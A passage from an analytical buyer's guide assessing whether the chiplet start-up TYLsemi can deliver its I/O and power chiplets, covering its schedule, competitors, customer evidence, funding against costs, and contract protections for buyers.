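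## Judging whether the supplier can deliver

Reserving wafers helps only if TYLsemi has a working chiplet to make on them. As of early December 2026, it doesn't appear to have announced a tape-out of any chiplet, and it has published no measurements. For now, customers have to judge the company by its schedule, its founders' record, its other customers and its funding.

### From a design to a product

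Engineers first design a chiplet and check it in simulation. Many companies then make **test silicon**, a small die containing only the riskiest circuits, such as the SerDes. After that they tape out the complete chiplet and send the first working **samples** to customers, who look for faults the supplier missed.

**Qualification** tests whether the chiplet will last. The 1,000-hour heat test commonly uses 77 parts from each of three production lots. If none of the 231 parts fails, the supplier can be 90% confident that fewer than 1% of its parts would fail the same test. A few hand-picked samples can't provide that confidence. In **volume production**, the last stage, the supplier has to keep quality and yield steady over a long run.

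"Production-ready" would normally describe a product that has passed qualification. None of TYLsemi's products seems to be close to that stage.

| Product | Stage, on public evidence | Next date given |
|---|---|---|
| TYL.IO PCIe | Design | Samples in the second half of 2027 |
| TYL.Power | Design | Samples in 2027 |
| TYL.IO Scale | Next after the PCIe chiplet | None |
| TYL.IO EIC | On the roadmap | None |
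| TYL.Mem | Planned | None |
| TYL.Forge | Looking for lead customers | Customers' processors on the market in 2029 or 2030 |

Gupta estimates six or seven months for fabrication, assembly, testing and qualification, so samples of the first chiplet in the second half of 2027 imply a tape-out between about December 2026 and June 2027. That PCIe chiplet was therefore probably still a design when TYLsemi called its portfolio production-ready in July.

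The company may mean that it is building its chiplets from circuits that already work in other products. In TYLsemi's press release, Jim Handy of the research firm Objective Analysis used the phrase "pre-validated, standards-based silicon". But TYLsemi hasn't identified those circuits or said who validated them.

Gupta's six or seven months may also be optimistic. SiPearl, the French processor designer now working with Egis, taped out its Rhea1 processor around June 2025 and expected samples in early 2026, according to insideHPC's *SiPearl Tapes-out HPC and AI Chip Rhea1, Closes €130m Series A* (2025). Tom's Hardware reported that the samples arrived in mid-May 2026, about 11 months after tape-out. SiPearl's *Press corner* dates the first deliveries to a customer to 22 September, about 15 months after tape-out. It took this long even though SiPearl's chief executive, Philippe Notton, says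 the chip was "right the first time".

A small I/O chiplet should be quicker to make and test than Rhea1, which is a large processor with HBM. But if TYLsemi's chiplet took as long as Rhea1, samples would arrive between November 2027 and May 2028. A respin, which adds eight to ten months, would also push production-quality samples into 2028, even if everything else stayed on Gupta's schedule. Customers could still sell processors in 2029 after one such delay. A second delay could last until August 2029, which would probably push those processors to 2030.

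### Whether TYLsemi is first

TYLsemi claims to be the first company to supply chiplets for I/O, power and memory together with a design service. It hasn't delivered any of these chiplets yet, and other companies have already offered several parts of the idea.

Gupta presented one of them. Alphawave Semi (2024) also called its 7nm I/O chiplet an industry first, and in the announcement he said customers could "quickly and easily mix and match" their custom chips with Alphawave's I/O or memory-expansion chiplets. Alphawave already had a custom design service, so TYLsemi's plan mainly adds the power chiplet.

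TYLsemi's first chiplet would still be a large technical advance. The chiplet from Alphawave, the founders' former company, reached its top speed only with Ethernet. With 16 lanes of PCIe 6.0, it would carry about 1 terabit per second in each direction, a quarter of what TYLsemi plans. Alphawave also had a 3nm UCIe link working with TSMC's CoWoS packaging, according to an announcement that TechPowerUp reprinted. This is good evidence that Alphawave's engineers could build such circuits, though Alphawave now belongs to Qualcomm.

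It is unclear whether any customer shipped a product containing Alphawave's chiplet. The announcement covered only the tape-out and named no buyer. Gupta should know how well the chiplet sold, so a prospective customer should ask him.

MSquare Technology, a chip-design company founded in 2021, exhibited its ML100 I/O die in Taipei in May 2025. MSquare's *Powering AI with Chiplet Innovation* (2025) describes it as a chiplet with a UCIe link on one side and an HBM3 interface on the other. Although it is called an I/O die, it is closer to the planned TYL.Mem than to TYL.IO. It moves up to 1 terabyte per second, about half of what one HBM4 stack delivers. MSquare named no customer for it either.

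Other companies have tried to sell ready-made chiplets for cheaper products. YorChip, a Silicon Valley start-up, planned a secure data-acquisition chiplet with Siloxit, with samples in the third quarter of 2024 and volume production in early 2025. There is no clear public sign that it met those dates. According to CIO&Leader's *Cadence Launches Partner Ecosystem to Accelerate Chiplet Time to Market*, Cadence has since started a partner programme that also covers standards-based I/O and memory chiplets for data centres.

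TYLsemi may become the first company to sell I/O, power and memory chiplets together with a design service. But it matters more to a buyer whether any company has built a good business selling chiplets to many customers, and none of these examples shows that one has.

#### What Gupta thinks has changed

Gupta told Tom's Hardware that people have discussed chiplets "for seven or eight years", but that three things have changed in the last three or four. Several companies now offer advanced packaging in volume, UCIe has given the industry a common way to connect chiplets, and customers worry more about depending on one supplier.

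The argument about standards has some support. The South Korean company Rebellions built Rebel 100, which Tom's Hardware describes as one of the first AI accelerators made of several UCIe chiplets. But Rebellions designed all four compute chiplets, so it didn't have to make another company's product work with its own. The UCIe Consortium (2025) had more than 140 members by August 2025, which shows wide interest, but joining a consortium costs far less than designing a chiplet.

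Alphawave's chiplet came out in 2024, well within the period Gupta describes, and already used UCIe 1.1 and TSMC's packaging technology. If it sold poorly, those technologies don't explain why TYLsemi's should sell well. The move to more expensive 2nm compute dies is a better argument for TYLsemi.

### The evidence for customers

TYLsemi's press release presents "Tier-1 customer engagements" as validation of its technology. An engagement can be anything from a paid contract to a series of meetings, and customers can't have tested TYLsemi's chiplets because the company hasn't made any. SiliconANGLE reports that TYLsemi is also working with "a number of early partners" through TYL.Forge. Neither source names the customers or partners.

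In an undated job advertisement for a chip architect, TYLsemi says it has "paying customers" and letters of intent, but also "a clear path to revenue". This seems inconsistent, because paying customers would already bring in revenue. The payments may be small, or they may be for design work, which TYLsemi can do before it has any chiplets. Payments for design work would show that some companies trust its engineers, but not that they will buy its chiplets.

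Letters of intent are weaker evidence because they usually don't commit the customer to buying anything. Job advertisements are also meant to attract applicants. Another advertisement, from TYLsemi, describes the company as in its "earliest and most consequential stage", which fits the rest of the evidence better.

The lack of customer names isn't suspicious in itself. Chip customers often forbid suppliers to identify them because an order can reveal product plans. But TYLsemi could arrange for a serious buyer to speak to an existing customer in confidence, and it would be informative if TYLsemi refused.

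### Egis as investor, possible customer and competitor

Egis is the only company that has publicly said it might use TYLsemi's chiplets. Its chairman, Steve Lo, called them "highly complementary to our roadmap", but he spoke of integrating them into "future" platforms, which may not include Mobius100.

Mobius100 has developed quickly since October 2025, when Egis's subsidiary Alcor Micro showed an eight-core emulation of it, according to the Taiwanese news site cnyes. An emulation runs a chip's design on other hardware before the chip exists. EconoTimes' *Egis and SiPearl Target 2027 Engineering Samples for M100 CPU* (2026) describes the current plan for a processor with two dies in one package, made on N3P, one of TSMC's 3nm processes. The design has 140 cores, 12 of them spares, and eight UCIe 2.0 interfaces for standard packages. Egis and SiPearl expect engineering samples in 2027 and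 volume production in the second half of 2028.

To have samples in 2027, the designers must settle most of the layout before TYLsemi's own samples arrive, so a TYLsemi chiplet would have to fit the connections they have already planned. If each of the eight interfaces has the basic 16 data wires and runs at 32 GT/s, the top speed in UCIe 2.0, the eight together carry 512 gigabytes per second each way. One TYL.IO PCIe chiplet at full speed would use all eight interfaces, leaving none for accelerators. Combining several sets of wires in each interface would provide more capacity. Either way, TYLsemi would need a version of the chiplet for standard packages.

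Egis may not need the PCIe chiplet. Its exhibitor entry for the MWC Barcelona technology fair, *Egis Technology Inc*, describes a server compute die with Egis's own UCIe and PCIe circuits "embedded inside". That entry covers an earlier design with 32 cores, so the plan may have changed. Arm's *AI HPC Server's latest Lego-like architecture* describes a plan by Egis and Alcor to combine separate CPU, accelerator and I/O chips, which is more promising for TYLsemi. Egis may be more likely to use TYL.Power than TYL.IO, because Lo specifically mentioned voltage regulators and the designs Egis promotes are mainly for connections.

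#### Where Egis competes

Egis also sells much of what TYLsemi wants to sell. InPsytech offers UCIe designs for processes from 22nm to 2nm, according to Egis Technology. Alcor designs chiplet-based processors for other companies and has experience with CoWoS. Egis Technology's *Design Service & Package Revolution* promotes this as a "one-stop service" from design to manufacturing, which is close to the promise of TYL.Forge.

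At least one start-up, Taiwan's Skymizer, has already chosen Egis. The two companies are developing an AI chip on TSMC's 12nm process, using LPDDR5 memory. *Skymizer partners with Egis to develop 12nm and 6nm AI accelerators* (Liu, 2026) reports that three cards drawing 750 watts in total could run a model with 3 trillion parameters. That is about a tenth of the power of a comparable system of Nvidia H100s. Skymizer is the kind of emerging AI company Gupta hopes to attract, and it avoids the 3nm shortage by using an older process.

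On 4 December 2026, Egis's board approved buying about 95% of 創星電路設計, which designs memory controllers and high-speed interfaces. According to cnyes, Egis will use the company to develop logic dies for memory, aimed at AI and chiplet products. If the purchase goes through, Egis will overlap with TYLsemi in connectivity, memory and design services, and power will be the clearest difference between the two companies.

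Egis competes with TYLsemi but can still be a useful investor, because it understands the technology and could buy chiplets that would take it too long to develop. But TYLsemi's other customers might not want Egis to learn about their designs. TYLsemi hasn't disclosed whether Egis has a board seat, so customers should ask about that and about who can see their data.

#### The alliance with SiPearl

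TYLsemi has no announced role in the partnership between Egis and SiPearl. Neither EconoTimes nor SiPearl's list of announcements mentions one. InPsytech provides the UCIe circuits, and SiPearl plans to use the Mobius100 design in its next processor, Rhea2. Alcor also plans to buy €5 million of warrants in SiPearl, which would give it the right to buy shares later.

SiPearl has since found another potential source of connection circuits. In November it signed a non-binding memorandum with SkyeChip, a Malaysian company that licenses designs for memory interfaces and links between dies. Design & Reuse's *SkyeChip and SiPearl explore collaboration for a next generation Arm Neoverse CSS* describes plans for a joint venture, 51% owned by SkyeChip, to develop another Arm-based platform.

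These deals don't rule out a sale by TYLsemi, because SkyeChip and InPsytech license circuits, while TYLsemi wants to sell finished dies. Mobius100's open UCIe connections could make such a sale easier. But Egis and SiPearl have planned two processors without announcing a role for TYLsemi.

### What $43 million can pay for

TYLsemi hasn't published its budget or headcount, and TSMC doesn't publish its prices for mask sets, so any estimate needs assumptions.

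TYLsemi is building a design centre in Bangalore. If it employs 80 people there and in California, at an average cost of $250,000 a year each, including design software, it would spend about $29 million from July 2026 to the end of 2027. That would leave $14 million of the round for making chiplets. With 120 people, staff and software would use up the whole $43 million before TYLsemi paid for any silicon.

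If a full set of masks costs $20 million for 3nm and $4 million for 16nm, again only for illustration, taping out one I/O chiplet and one power chiplet would cost $24 million, $10 million more than the 80-person company would have left. TYLsemi could avoid most of that cost by putting its first versions on a shared wafer run, in which several companies' designs use the same masks. It would get enough dies for samples but still need its own masks for volume production.

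On these assumptions, the money TYLsemi raised in July can plausibly pay for first samples of both chiplets, but probably not also for volume production, a 3nm respin and the larger TYL.IO Scale chiplet. By comparison, SEMIFIVE's contract covering the development of a single AI accelerator is worth $52 million, more than TYLsemi's entire July raise.

Fees from TYL.Forge customers could make the money last longer, but serving those customers would create more work for the same engineers. A demanding early customer could delay the chiplets that all the others are waiting for.

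Funding at other companies gives a rough idea of what such work costs.

| Company | Known funding | Product | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| TYLsemi | $43m | I/O and power chiplets, design service | Samples due in 2027 |
| PowerLattice | $31m | Power chiplet | Has announced a product |
| Eliyan | $40m, then $60m | Circuits for links between dies | Working 5nm and 3nm silicon |
| SiPearl | €130m Series A | Server processors | First deliveries in September 2026 |
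| Celestial AI | $175m Series C | Optical links for memory and compute | Not compared here |

Eliyan is the most encouraging comparison. It had working 5nm silicon less than a year after raising $40 million, according to SiliconANGLE's *Eliyan's chiplet interconnect technology reaches key manufacturing milestone* (2023). It later made a 3nm version that ran at 64 gigabits per second per contact, according to an announcement reprinted by TechPowerUp. But a link between dies is only one part of TYLsemi's planned chiplet, which also needs PCIe circuits that work over much longer wires. BriefGlance's *Chiplet Startups Take Center Stage at Premier 2026 Summit* reports that Eliyan raised another $60 million and that Celestial AI also raised funding.

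A complete processor can take years to develop. SiPearl, which employs 200 people and has support from France and the European Union, began operating in January 2020 but didn't deliver its first processors until September 2026. TYLsemi's chiplets are much simpler, but a TYL.Forge customer is asking for something closer to a complete processor.

TYLsemi will probably need to raise more money around the time its first samples arrive. Good samples would make that much easier, but a serious fault would create both a technical problem and a funding problem. Customers need a contract that still protects them if that happens.

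### If TYLsemi fails or changes hands

A start-up's working chiplet may become unavailable if the company runs out of money or a new owner decides to stop selling it. Gupta's career includes the sales of OpenFive and Alphawave to new owners. TYLsemi tells job applicants that its team has "built and exited semiconductor companies at scale", and an exit usually means selling the company or listing its shares.

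A customer can ask TYLsemi to place the chiplet's design files with an independent agent, who would release them if TYLsemi failed. To keep the chiplet in production, the customer would also need permission from the owners of any licensed circuits in it, and TSMC's agreement to make more wafers from TYLsemi's existing masks, because switching to another foundry would require a new physical design.

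The contract should bind any new owner of the supplier to the same prices and delivery terms for an agreed period. It should also restrict who can see the customer's design, since that owner could be a competitor of the customer.

Ideally, a second company would make an interchangeable chiplet, but probably none will at first. Buying stock in advance is more realistic. At the $62 per chiplet in the earlier cost example, the 400,000 I/O chiplets for 100,000 accelerators would cost about $25 million. That is a lot to pay early, but redesigning the compute die for a different supplier would probably cost more. Bare dies also keep for years in dry storage.

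### What a buyer should ask for

Some customers will want evidence before it is available. A customer that signs with a mature design in January 2027 would tape out its compute die between July and October, about when TYLsemi expects its first I/O samples. The customer would then have fixed its half of the UCIe link before anyone had measured TYLsemi's half. Waiting a few months for those measurements would cost less than a respin.

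To be 95% confident that a link makes fewer than one error in a million billion bits, engineers have to send about three million billion bits without an error. A 64-wire UCIe link at 32 GT/s can send that many in about 24 minutes, so TYLsemi can easily repeat the test at different temperatures and voltages.

Promises of packaging capacity need as much scrutiny. Nvidia has signed a $1.5 billion, multi-year agreement with Amkor, one of the alternative packagers Gupta mentioned, according to Evertiq's *Nvidia, Amkor sign $1.5 billion chip packaging agreement* (2026). That is about 35 times what TYLsemi raised in July, so a general assurance that Amkor is an option is weak evidence that TYLsemi can get capacity there.

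Early customers have some bargaining power, because TYLsemi needs a customer it can name before it raises more money.

| Stage | What to ask for | What a good answer includes |
|---|---|---|
| Before signing | Customer references and finances | A confidential call with a paying customer, and enough cash to reach volume production |
| Before signing | Rights if TYLsemi fails or is sold | Design files held by an agent, permission from circuit owners, and direct access to wafers |
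| Before the compute die's tape-out | Measured link error rates | Results from real silicon at full speed, across the temperature and voltage range |
| Before the compute die's tape-out | A test with another company's UCIe circuits | The same speed and package type as the customer's product |
| When samples arrive | IVR efficiency at full load | Above about 88% for the 1,000-watt example, or 80% for the 2,000-watt one |
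| Before ordering in volume | Qualification results | Parts from three production lots, with every failure explained |
| Before ordering in volume | Reserved wafers, packaging and test time | Quantities and dates in the customer's name, with compensation for delay |
| Before ordering in volume | A second source | An interchangeable chiplet, or enough stock to cover a redesign |
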